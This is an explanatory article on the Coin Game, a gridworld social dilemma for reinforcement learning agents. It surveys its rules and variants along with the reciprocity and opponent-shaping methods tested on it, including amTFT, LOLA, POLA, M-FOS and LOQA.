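# The Coin Game: a gridworld social dilemma for learning agents

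## The rules, the payoffs and why they form a dilemma

The Coin Game is a two-player computer game in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid and pick up red and blue coins. A player earns one point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Researchers use the game to study whether artificial agents that each pursue only their own score can come to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) introduced the game as Coins in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, first posted in 2017. A few months later, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested their learning method LOLA on it in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* and called it the Coin Game, which became its usual name.

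### Learning agents and the prisoner's dilemma

Each player learns by reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour through trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. It learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the Coin Game, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the state of the board as input and outputs a probability for each move.

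The conflict between the two players resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. In Foerster and colleagues' version, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. A player who defects therefore loses 1 point less than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. This makes mutual defection the only Nash equilibrium (the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone), even though each would lose less if both cooperated.

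In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly, and each can base its choices on earlier rounds. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. A player facing tit-for-tat does best to cooperate, because the other player will answer each defection by defecting in the next round. Two tit-for-tat players each lose 1 point per round, while two players who always defect each lose 2. Cooperating on condition that the other player does too is called reciprocity. But defecting is still the best reply to a player who always defects, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and learning agents can settle into it.

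### The original rules

Lerer and Peysakhovich use a 5×5 board. On every step, each player must move up, down, left or right. The board holds at most one coin. When it is empty, a new coin appears with probability 0.1 per step, in a random colour and on a random square, so the board stays empty for about ten steps between coins. A player collects the coin by moving onto it and gains 1 point. If the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The game has a small chance of ending on every step and lasts 500 steps on average. A player's payoff is its own point total.

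Both players see the whole board. The network's input is four 5×5 grids of zeros and ones, two for the players' positions and two for the coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich don't say what happens when both players reach the coin on the same step or when a player walks into the edge of the board.

Each coin belongs to the player of the same colour. It adds one point to the players' joint total if its owner takes it and subtracts one if the other player does, so the pair does best when each player leaves the other's coins alone. But a blue player next to a red coin can gain a point in a single move by taking it, while the red player loses two.

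### What a coin is worth to each player

A simplified calculation shows how these rules produce a dilemma. A player cooperates by taking only coins of their own colour and defects by taking coins of any colour. Suppose the two colours are equally likely, a coin only one player wants always goes to that player, and a coin both players want goes to each half the time. The average payoffs per coin are as follows.

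- **Two cooperators** each take the half of the coins that match their colour, and get 0.5 each.
- **Two defectors** each take half of all coins, which is worth 0.5. Each also loses 2 points on the quarter of coins that have its colour but go to the other player, which costs 0.5. The result is 0 each.
- **A defector facing a cooperator** takes every coin of its own colour and half of the cooperator's, three quarters of all coins, and gets 0.75. The cooperator takes the remaining quarter and loses 2 points on another quarter, which leaves it at −0.25.

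*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) labels such payoffs R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection), T (the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator) and S (the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector). In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, and here 0.75 > 0.5 > 0 > −0.25. Switching from cooperating to defecting gains a player 0.25 per coin whatever the other player does, and reduces the other player's payoff by 0.75 per coin.

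Lerer and Peysakhovich measured the same four payoffs with trained neural networks. They obtained cooperators by rewarding each agent with the sum of both players' points, and defectors by rewarding each agent with its own points alone. Agents on the shared reward learned to pick up only matching coins, while agents on the selfish reward picked up everything. The two researchers then matched the policies against each other, with 1,000 games for each pairing. (The paper's two tournament tables have swapped captions; the figures below come from the one headed "Coins".)

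| Player's policy, other's policy | Payoff | Simplified, per coin | Trained policies, per game | Trained policies, divided by 136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | R | 0.5 | 68 | 0.50 |
| Defect, defect | P | 0 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Defect, cooperate | T | 0.75 | 109 | 0.80 |
| Cooperate, defect | S | −0.25 | −56 | −0.41 |

The last column divides by 136, the number of coins that two cooperators collected together if neither ever took a wrong one. The payoffs are again ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma, but exploitation was harsher than in the simplified calculation, mainly because the calculation leaves out speed. If the cooperator took only coins of its own colour and the defector got every coin of its own, payoffs of 109 and −56 imply that the defector reached about 61% of the cooperator's coins first, rather than the half assumed in the calculation. Lerer and Peysakhovich remark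 that a fully trained defector grabs coins very quickly. The cooperator had trained with a partner that learned to leave its coins alone, so it probably had little practice at racing for them.

The calculation also ignores time. If one player declines to take a coin, it stays on the board until its owner arrives, and no new coin can appear until then. This matters little under the original rules, because walking to a coin takes about three moves on average, while the board stays empty for ten steps between coins. The measured payoffs support this, since 109 and −56 together imply about 136 coins per game when one player defects, the same number as when both cooperate. The delay matters much more if a new coin appears as soon as the last one is gone. Walking then takes up nearly all of the game, and two players who take every coin they can collect more coins in total than two who leave each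 other's coins alone.

These payoffs come from a game much longer than 500 steps, since 136 coins need well over 1,000 steps at one coin per ten empty steps. Lerer and Peysakhovich used the random length in training but a fixed length in the tournament, which they do not report. The ordering of the four payoffs is informative, but their size depends on that fixed length.

### How it differs from the iterated prisoner's dilemma

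The Coin Game's payoffs have the same ordering as those of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating takes more than choosing a single action. In a matrix game, which a table of choices and payoffs describes completely, a player cooperates by choosing the action labelled "cooperate", as *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) points out. In the Coin Game, a player can only move up, down, left or right, and whether it is cooperating depends on where a series of moves leads.

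Suppose the coin is red and the blue player steps towards it. Blue may be about to steal the coin, or it may have moved that way by chance, since the original rules force a move on every step and a player with nothing to fetch will sometimes approach the coin. Each further step in the same direction makes theft more likely, but red can be certain only when blue lands on the coin, and by then red has lost two points.

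Retaliation is also slow. In the matrix game, a tit-for-tat player answers a defection in the next round. In the Coin Game, red can retaliate only by taking a blue coin. One coin of random color appears every ten empty steps, so a blue one takes about twenty steps to appear, not counting walking time. Red must also remember the theft, because the board shows only where the players and the coin are now. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that players cannot maintain cooperation in Coins without some form of memory. Their agent, a version of tit-for-tat for games of this kind, keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by deviating.

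The players also have to learn to navigate the grid. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a policy that depends only on the previous round consists of five probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of that round. The original Coin Game has up to 31,875 board positions (25 squares for each player, multiplied by 50 possible coins or none), even without counting history, which is why the agents use neural networks. Having to learn the grid also makes their behaviour harder to interpret than in the matrix game, because an agent that takes the wrong coins early in training may be selfish or may not yet have learned to tell the colours apart.

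### Two definitions of a social dilemma

Informally, a social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all do. The literature around the Coin Game contains two formal definitions, which classify some games differently.

Lerer and Peysakhovich call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximises the sum of the two players' expected rewards, and they call a game a social dilemma if no cooperative pair is an equilibrium. In such a game, whenever one player always cooperates, the other can earn more by exploiting it. Players may still reach the cooperative payoffs with other policies. For example, two players who each cooperate until the first defection, and defect forever after, will cooperate throughout. Their policies do not count as cooperative in this strict sense because they include defection in situations that never arise.

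Leibo and colleagues start from the table of four payoffs. A two-choice game is a social dilemma on their account if it meets four conditions:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear.

To extend this to games of many moves, Leibo and colleagues sort policies into a cooperating set and a defecting set, let members of the two sets play each other, and enter the long-run payoffs in the payoff table. If the table meets the conditions for a social dilemma from some starting state, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Sorting the policies requires a measure of behaviour and two thresholds, because cooperation in such games comes in degrees and some policies belong in neither set. In their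 own fruit-gathering game, they measured how often a player fired a beam that removes its rival from the board. In the Coin Game, the natural measure is the own-colour share, the fraction of collected coins that match the collector's colour.

The two definitions classify the Stag Hunt differently. In this game, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter whose partner deserts gets nothing. Hunting the stag together maximises the joint payoff and is also an equilibrium, so the game is not a dilemma under Lerer and Peysakhovich's definition. Leibo and colleagues' definition includes it because fear alone is enough. Later work has tended to keep this broader definition. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) restates it, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026) adapts it to players whose payoffs differ.

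The choice makes no difference for Coins, because the tournament payoffs of 68, 2, 109 and −56 meet all four conditions, with both greed and fear present. A committed cooperator is open to exploitation, since defecting against it earns 109 and cooperating earns 68. This prisoner's dilemma ordering establishes that the Coin Game contains a conflict of interest, but not that agents will learn to handle that conflict as they do in the matrix game. Leibo and colleagues' two test games, the fruit-gathering game and one about wolves hunting in a pack, both reduced to a prisoner's dilemma, yet the same change to the conditions of play encouraged cooperation in one and discouraged it in the other.

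### Versions of the game

Later researchers kept the two colours but changed nearly everything else. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) give full rules for a common variant with two coins on the board, using the code for *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* as their source. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) changed the payoffs to study payments that make it in an agent's interest to cooperate.

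| Version | Board | Coins | Moves and length | Points | Both players reach a coin together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | 5×5 | At most one; probability 0.1 per step of a new one when the board is empty | Four moves; 500 steps on average in training | +1 for any coin; −2 to the owner if the other player takes it | Unspecified |
| Foerster and colleagues (LOLA) | Size unspecified | One; the next appears, in a random colour, once a player takes the last | Unspecified | As in the original | Unspecified |
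| Lee and colleagues | 3×3, with edges that wrap around | One red and one blue at all times | Four moves or stay; 16 steps, of which 15 score | As in the original | Both get +1; the owner also gets −2 |
| Ivanov and colleagues | 7×7 (also 3×3) | Appear at random on the grid | 50 steps (20 on the 3×3 board) | +1 for one's own colour, +0.2 for the other; no loss to the owner | Follows the code of the RLlib software library |

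The two-coin version is much easier to navigate than the original. On a 3×3 board with wrap-around edges, no square is more than two moves from any other. A player that goes only for its own coin reaches it in one step from five of the nine squares and in two steps from the other four, an average of 1.44 steps. Two perfect cooperators would therefore earn about 0.69 points each per step, ignoring the times when both coins land on the same square. The temptation to defect also has a different source, because a cooperator in the single-coin game has nothing to collect while the other player's coin is on the board, whereas in the two-coin game its own coin is always there and defecting only reduces the number of steps to the next coin.

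On such a small board the players will often reach a coin together, so the rule for ties affects the payoffs. When both reach a red coin, Lee and colleagues' rule leaves red at −1 and blue at +1. If every contested coin ended in a tie, a lone defector in the simplified calculation would get 1 per coin instead of 0.75, and its victim −0.5 instead of −0.25. *JaxMARL* (2023), which presents a software library of multi-agent test environments, has an equivalent rule in which the coin duplicates and both players collect it. Closely related versions also differ in details such as the number of actions. Lee and colleagues note that the code released with M-FOS, an earlier method for steering what the other player learns, allows four actions where theirs allows five.

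Changes to the payoffs affect the dilemma more. With Ivanov and colleagues' numbers, the simplified calculation gives 0.55 for a lone defector, 0.5 for each of two cooperators, 0.3 for each of two defectors and 0.25 for a lone cooperator. The payoffs are still ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the dilemma is much milder. Defecting gains only 0.05 per coin, and two defectors get 60% of what they would have got by both cooperating, whereas in the original game they get nothing.

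Other changes remove the dilemma altogether. In *eQMARL* (2024), a study of quantum methods for multi-agent learning, the player who takes a coin of the wrong colour loses the 2 points itself. Against a cooperator, a player then averages 0 per coin by defecting and 0.5 by cooperating. Against a defector, it averages −0.25 by defecting and 0.25 by cooperating, so neither greed nor fear gives it a reason to defect. *Multi-Agent Quantum Reinforcement Learning using Evolutionary Optimization* (2023) makes the two players a team by giving them a common reward, +1 when a player takes its own coin and −1 when it takes the other's. Under either set of rules, an agent that leaves the other's coins alone maximises its own reward. *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (2018) uses the name "Coin Game" for an unrelated game, in which two teammates on an 8×8 board with twelve coins in three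 colours must work out from each other's behaviour which colours are worth collecting.

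## Lerer and Peysakhovich's tit-for-tat agent

Lerer and Peysakhovich built Coins to test an agent that can train on the game for as long as its designer likes, but then plays an unknown partner only once. The agent has to cooperate with a cooperative partner without letting a selfish one exploit it, and it has no earlier games with that partner to tell it which kind it is facing. Following tit-for-tat, Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted the agent to be simple to understand, begin by cooperating, retaliate against defection and then return to cooperation.

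Such an agent does not emerge from self-play, the usual training method, in which an agent trains against a copy of itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained selfish agents this way in 100 runs, and the agents settled into mutual defection, with both players trying to take every coin.

### How the agent works

Their alternative is approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. "Markov" means that what happens next in the game depends only on the current state and the players' moves, and "approximate" refers to the neural networks, which only estimate the best policies. The agent combines two trained policies with a fixed rule for switching between them:

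1. Before the game, the designer trains the cooperative and selfish policies described earlier, one on the summed reward and one on the selfish reward.
2. The agent starts with the cooperative policy. Each time the partner moves, the agent estimates how much the partner gained compared with making the cooperative move.
3. It adds these gains to a running total, the debit.
4. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k steps and resets the debit to zero.
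5. It then returns to the cooperative policy.

The gain from a single move is

d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*),

where s is the current state, a is the partner's actual move and a* is the move that the cooperative policy would have made. Q(s, a) is the total reward the partner can expect if it makes move a now and both players cooperate from then on. The agent estimates the two values by simulation. It plays copies of the game forward from the current position, some with the actual move and some with the cooperative one, and compares the partner's average points.

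This deals with the ambiguity of a blue player stepping towards a red coin. Because Q is calculated as if blue will cooperate afterwards, the step itself adds almost nothing to the debit, while landing on the coin adds about one point.

The punishment must last long enough to make cheating unprofitable. The agent therefore chooses k so that

V(cooperate) − V(defect for k steps, then cooperate) > α × debit,

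where V is the partner's expected reward when both players behave as described, and α is a safety margin greater than 1. A higher threshold makes the agent more tolerant of errors in its own estimates, but lets the partner get away with more. A higher α makes cheating more expensive, but also raises the cost of punishing a partner by mistake.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 1.5 points, α is 1.2, and each player loses 0.04 points per step under mutual defection compared with mutual cooperation. Blue steals a red coin, which brings the debit to 1, and red does not punish it. Blue steals another, and the debit of 2 passes the threshold. The punishment must now take more than 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 points from blue, so it lasts 61 steps and takes 2.44. Blue gained only 2 points from the thefts, so it would have done better to cooperate. Red lost 4 points to the thefts and loses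 another 2.44 during the punishment, and the rule does not compensate it. If blue had stopped after stealing one coin, it would have kept its gain without being punished.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lerer and Peysakhovich's main theorem concerns an idealised agent that knows the policies and their values exactly and punishes every profitable deviation. The other player maximises its own reward by cooperating while the agent cooperates and defecting while the agent punishes. Since the agent starts by cooperating, a partner who plays this best response never triggers a punishment.

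A partner that deviates during cooperation gains some amount, and the agent chooses the punishment length k so that the partner loses more than it gained. The partner cannot shorten the punishment, so it may as well play selfishly too until the punishment ends.

Each step needs an assumption. Both players must do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection from every state, since otherwise defection would not work as a punishment. They must care enough about future rewards that a punishment of some finite length k outweighs the gain from defecting. The selfish policy must be the partner's best reply while the punishment lasts. If there are several cooperative policies, they must be interchangeable, so that one player's policy works with the other's. The theorem does not cover how much the agent loses to a partner who defects anyway, or how well the agent works with estimated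 values and a threshold above zero.

### The Coins tournament

The tournament that produced the four payoffs in the previous section also tested the approximate version of the agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich scored each strategy on three measures:

- **Self-match** is the strategy's payoff against itself.
- **Safety** is its payoff against a defector, minus what a defector gets against another defector. A negative number is the price of trying to cooperate.
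- **Incentive to cooperate** is what a cooperator gets against the strategy, minus what a defector gets against it. A positive number means that the partner does better to cooperate.

The values for the two simple policies follow from the four payoffs.

| Strategy | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
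| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

Only amTFT gives its partner a higher payoff for cooperating than for defecting. It gets 93% of the full cooperative payoff when it plays itself, and it loses 16 points to a defector, compared with 58 for an unconditional cooperator.

amTFT loses those 16 points because it returns to cooperation after each punishment, which gives a persistent defector a new chance to exploit it. An agent gets −56 if a defector exploits it throughout and 2 if both defect throughout, so amTFT's −14 roughly corresponds to being open to exploitation for 28% of the game. The same mixture would give the defector about 32 points, so it would still gain from amTFT's forgiveness compared with the 2 it would get against another defector, though it could get 68 by cooperating with a cooperator.

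Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a harsher strategy, Grim, which cooperates until its partner makes a move it did not predict and then defects for the rest of the game. Grim scored only 2 against itself, the same as two defectors. Two cooperating networks sometimes choose different moves, for instance when two routes to a coin are equally short, and Grim treats any such difference as defection. amTFT ignores these differences because taking another route to the same coin gains the partner almost nothing.

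### Teaching a selfish learner

The tournament partners had fixed policies. In another experiment, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent against an amTFT agent that did not learn. The new agent maximised only its own points, but it learned to cooperate. Taking coins of the other agent's colour led to punishments that lowered its own score, so it learned by ordinary trial and error to avoid those coins.

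Later work suggests that it helped for the agent to switch abruptly between policies. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained selfish agents alongside "imitators", which receive an extra reward for being as considerate as their partner. One kind of imitator used a measure of consideration that the designers specified, a count of recent thefts, and the other learned to estimate consideration itself. The board was 5×5 and could hold several coins at once. Both kinds of imitator led to higher total payoffs than selfish training, but neither reached the near-perfect cooperation that Lerer and Peysakhovich had obtained. Eccles and colleagues made no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. They attribute the gap to the fact that an agent switching between two distinct policies gives a learner a much clearer signal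 than one that adjusts gradually.

### The cost of simulation

amTFT has to simulate the game while playing it. A network could estimate Q instead, but it is hard to train one accurately enough. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, proposed a cheaper agent that looks only at its own points. It cooperates while its total is above a threshold and defects while it is below. The threshold lies between what it would expect to have by then with a cooperative partner and with a defecting one, and the designer can compute it before the game. On an 8×8 version of Coins, this agent did as well as amTFT.

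The two agents differ when rewards depend heavily on luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared them in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 20 points with probability 0.1, an average loss of 2. Against a defector over 1,000 steps, the results-based agent, which needs less computation, scored 12.2 points below mutual defection, and amTFT scored 3.1 below. A run of luck can hide defection from an agent that waits for results, whereas amTFT responds to the expected effect of each move. The results-based agent did better when paired with itself, with −0.2 to amTFT's −3.6. In Coins, a player always loses exactly two points when the other takes its coin, so amTFT's extra computation has little advantage there.

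### The objection that reciprocity is written in by hand

Foerster and colleagues describe this work as the closest to their own, but they object that in such methods the designers write reciprocity into the algorithm rather than having it emerge from learning, which they say limits how widely the method applies. They are right that reciprocity is written in. The networks learn how to collect coins, cooperatively or selfishly, but people wrote the rules for detecting, punishing and forgiving defection.

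Lerer and Peysakhovich, however, were trying to design one good agent. For that purpose, it does not matter whether the agent's reciprocity emerged or was programmed, because a partner faces the same incentives. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that methods for teaching a learning partner, such as LOLA, are meant for situations where the agent plays more than one game with the partner, and may require knowledge of how the partner updates its policy. amTFT does not need multiple games or this knowledge. But this reply does not address the complaint about generality.

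amTFT's success in Coins is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. Eccles and colleagues identify three conditions that would cause trouble for it: the agent has no accurate simulator, several different policies maximise the joint reward, or cooperation comes in degrees. They illustrate the second with a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. The joint reward is highest when some players clean and others eat, but it does not determine who does which. Coins avoids all three problems because its rules are easy to simulate, its colours determine which player should take each coin, and a player either takes the wrong coin or leaves it.

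It also needs to know its partner's rewards, both to train the cooperative policy and to calculate the debit. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) lists the switching approach among the work most closely related to its own, but aims to remove this requirement with an agent that learns only from its own reward.

Retaliation can also fail because a player has no suitable target. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies a four-player coin game. A player gains 2 points whenever anyone collects a coin of its colour and loses 1 when it collects another player's coin. In one arrangement, each player can help only the next player in a circle. A player who gets no help from the previous one then cannot retaliate against it directly, so two-player tit-for-tat fails.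 The paper's extension of tit-for-tat tracks who can help whom and who is doing so. It did better than selfish play but had difficulty detecting the pattern of cooperation.

### When players disagree about what cooperation is

Equating cooperation with the highest joint reward is hardly controversial in the original game, because the players are symmetric and the outcome is also fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) built a variant in which maximizing joint reward conflicts with fairness.

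Their asymmetric bargaining Coin Game always offers two coins. The players can collect the "cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total but benefits one player more than the other. A norm that also promotes equality lets the disadvantaged player occasionally take a disagreement coin.

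Stastny and colleagues trained some amTFT agents to maximise total reward and others to maximise a measure that penalises inequality. They also replaced the selfish punishment with one that minimises the partner's reward. They then paired agents from separate training runs and scored the results from 0, a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, the best possible result under one of the two measures. Pairs that maximised total reward scored 0.82, and pairs that maximised the inequality-penalising measure scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player maximised which measure.

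This difference probably arises because the norms clash only if each favours the player who holds it. If the advantaged player wants the highest total and the disadvantaged player wants equality, the disadvantaged player takes disagreement coins and the advantaged player treats this as cheating. Stastny and colleagues found that their agents sometimes classified moves that served an impartial norm as defection, and punished them. If instead the advantaged player wants equality and the disadvantaged player wants the highest total, each asks for less than the other would allow, so neither has a reason to punish the other.

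Norms can clash even without punishment. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, used a simpler game, a repeated matrix game in which the players get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Two agents that maximised the total payoff got about 4 and 1, and two that penalised inequality got 2 each. A mixed pair got 0 each because each agent kept to its own norm of cooperation.

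The 2021 paper's remedy is an agent that accepts more than one norm. If its partner's behaviour fits another acceptable norm, the agent chooses again among the norms it accepts, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 when the equality-minded player was flexible in this way, and to 0.91 when the total-maximising player was flexible instead. But flexibility can be exploited. An agent that accepts either norm ends up following its partner's norm whenever the partner accepts only one, so a designer who expects flexible partners has a reason to build an inflexible agent.

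## LOLA and later methods that influence the other player's learning

amTFT reciprocates because its designers programmed it to. Foerster and colleagues wanted agents to learn reciprocity for themselves, and they blamed the failure of ordinary training on a false assumption. A naive learner improves its own reward while treating the other player as a fixed part of the world, although the other player is learning too. An agent that uses their method, LOLA, looks for changes to its own policy that will lead the other player to learn something useful to it. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping.

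### The LOLA update

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two players' policies, such as the weights of their neural networks, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total reward each player can expect, with later rewards counting slightly less. After each batch of games, a naive learner changes its parameters by

δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, the direction in which small changes to θ₁ raise V₁ fastest, and δ is the step size. A LOLA agent expects the other player to take a step of this kind, Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂). It therefore maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its own return after that step. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can calculate how its own policy affects what the other player learns. For a small step, this gives the LOLA update:

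δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

- **δ ∇₁V₁** is the naive learner's update.
- **∇₂V₁** measures how the agent's return would change if the other player's parameters changed.
- **∇₁∇₂V₂** measures how the agent's parameters alter the direction in which the other player will learn.
- **η** is the step size that the agent expects the other player to use.

The shaping term is the product of the last three. It moves the agent towards policies that lead the other player, as it pursues its own reward, to learn actions that benefit the agent.

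The prisoner's dilemma shows why this favours reciprocity. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. If the game is played only once, red cannot affect blue's incentive to defect, so the shaping term is zero and LOLA reduces to naive learning.

In the repeated game, suppose red cooperates with probability x after blue has cooperated and y after blue has defected. By cooperating, blue loses 1 point now but gains 2(x − y) points on average in the next round. Blue therefore learns to cooperate if x − y is greater than about one half. The shaping term raises x and lowers y, which moves red towards tit-for-tat. As long as blue does not reciprocate, the naive term lowers both, because red loses a point each time it cooperates. Both terms make red more likely to defect after blue defects, but they have opposite effects after blue cooperates,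 so red learns to reciprocate only if the shaping term is strong enough.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, close to full defection. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54.

### LOLA in the Coin Game

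In the Coin Game, agents cannot calculate their expected returns exactly, so Foerster and colleagues had them estimate the gradients from batches of 4,000 games. Each policy was a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so an agent could remember that the other had taken its coin.

Over 10 training runs on Foerster and colleagues' version of the game, pairs of naive learners took coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins collected by pairs of LOLA agents were of the collector's own colour. These LOLA agents had direct access to each other's network weights, which an agent would not normally have. In another version of LOLA, each agent fitted a model to the other player's observed moves and used the model's weights instead. The own-colour share fell to about 60%. Foerster and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the fitted models, since many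 sets of weights produce the same behaviour and an agent cannot tell from the moves which set the other player has.

For players who ignore colour, about 50% of the coins they collect are their own colour, so an own-colour share of 60% is a weak result. If both players have a share of q, each averages q − 0.5 points per coin. That gives 0.3 points at 80% and 0.1 at 60%, compared with 0.5 under full cooperation.

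### POLA: penalising changes in behaviour

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues showed in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) that LOLA's result depends on how a policy is encoded. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents with policies stored as tables of five probabilities learned tit-for-tat. When neural networks represented the policies, the agents cooperated only 41% of the time after a round in which both had cooperated. Rewriting the five probabilities in different coordinates, which leaves the available policies unchanged, reduced this rate to zero.

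The reason is that LOLA takes steps in the space of parameters, where a step of a given size may change behaviour a lot or hardly at all, depending on the encoding. POLA, short for proximal LOLA, measures the change in behaviour instead. The agent chooses the new parameters θ₁′ that maximise

V₁(θ₁′, θ₂′) − β D(old policy, new policy),

where θ₂′ is the other player's expected response to θ₁′, D measures how far the probabilities of the agent's moves have shifted, and β sets the penalty for shifting them. The agent predicts the other player's response with a similar formula. Everything in the formula depends on behaviour alone, so two encodings of the same policy lead to the same update, provided that the best choice is unique.

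Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. Their Coin Game agents took 200 small steps per update, simulating two learning steps by the other player for each one. In the prisoner's dilemma, neural-network agents trained with a simpler approximation cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation and 2% after mutual defection. They retaliated less reliably, cooperating 45% of the time after the other player had exploited them.

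The POLA experiments used a Coin Game with a 3×3 board and one coin at a time, in alternating colours. POLA agents came close to the cooperative maximum of one third of a point per step each. Against a fixed opponent that took the shortest path to every coin, they scored close to 0, the best possible result. They cooperated slightly less when they used fitted models of the other player instead of its actual weights. LOLA agents quickly learned to always defect.

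This does not directly contradict LOLA's earlier 80%, because Zhao and colleagues estimated gradients differently and used shorter games and a larger network. But they also corrected errors in the original game code, including one that gave red every tie, and they say these errors make the original results irreproducible. Jakob Foerster, the first author of the LOLA paper, also co-authored the POLA paper. The 80% therefore comes from a faulty version of the game and is weak evidence of how LOLA performs under the intended rules.

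### M-FOS: shaping a whole course of learning

Both methods account for only a short stretch of the other player's learning. They also make an inconsistent assumption when two copies play each other, because each treats the other as an ordinary learner that doesn't try to shape its opponent. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) addressed both problems by treating the other player's whole course of learning as one long game, called the meta-game.

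Each move in the meta-game is the choice of a policy for an entire episode of the Coin Game, and the agent's reward is the points it earns in that episode. The other player then learns from the episode, and the agent chooses its next policy. By maximising its total reward over many episodes, the agent can learn to give up points early if this makes the other player more useful later. It needs no formula for how the other player learns, because it observes the effects of that learning and can train by ordinary reinforcement learning.

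In the Coin Game, the M-FOS agent has one network that summarizes the previous episode for a second network, which chooses the moves. Lu and colleagues trained it on a 3×3 board over sequences of 16 episodes, each 16 steps long. They compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that served as the naive learner.

| Pairing | First player's score | Second player's score | Total |
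|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, M-FOS | 20.56 | 20.56 | 41.12 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 44.26 | −24.62 | 19.64 |
| PPO, PPO | 4.25 | 4.25 | 8.50 |

M-FOS agents did better with each other than naive learners did, but an M-FOS agent earned more than twice as much by exploiting a naive learner. While being exploited, the naive learner became more likely over the episodes to collect coins of its own colour, yet it ended up far worse off than with another naive learner.

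Whether shaping leads to cooperation depends on the other player. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) states that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners but learns reciprocity when trained against itself. Lu and colleagues started self-play training with naive partners and gradually replaced them with M-FOS agents, because training two shaping agents together from the start was unstable. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* later simplified M-FOS and called the result Shaper.

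### LOQA: influencing what the other player's moves are worth

POLA must simulate the other player's learning, and M-FOS must learn across many episodes, which makes both expensive. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoided both costs by assuming that the other player favours moves it values highly. Specifically, the agent estimates the probability that blue makes move b in state s as

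π̂₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

where Q₂(s, b) is the total reward blue can expect after move b, and the sum runs over all of blue's possible moves b′. This reward depends partly on what red does next. If red responds to thefts by taking blue coins, stealing becomes less valuable to blue, and the formula predicts that blue will steal less. Red can therefore calculate how its own policy affects blue's behaviour without simulating any learning.

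Red's update weights each step of a game by red's advantage, which is how much better the players' moves at that step were for red than red could expect on average. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, red becomes more likely to repeat its own moves that had a positive advantage. LOQA adds a term that changes red's policy so that blue gains more from moves that help red, and therefore becomes more likely to make them.

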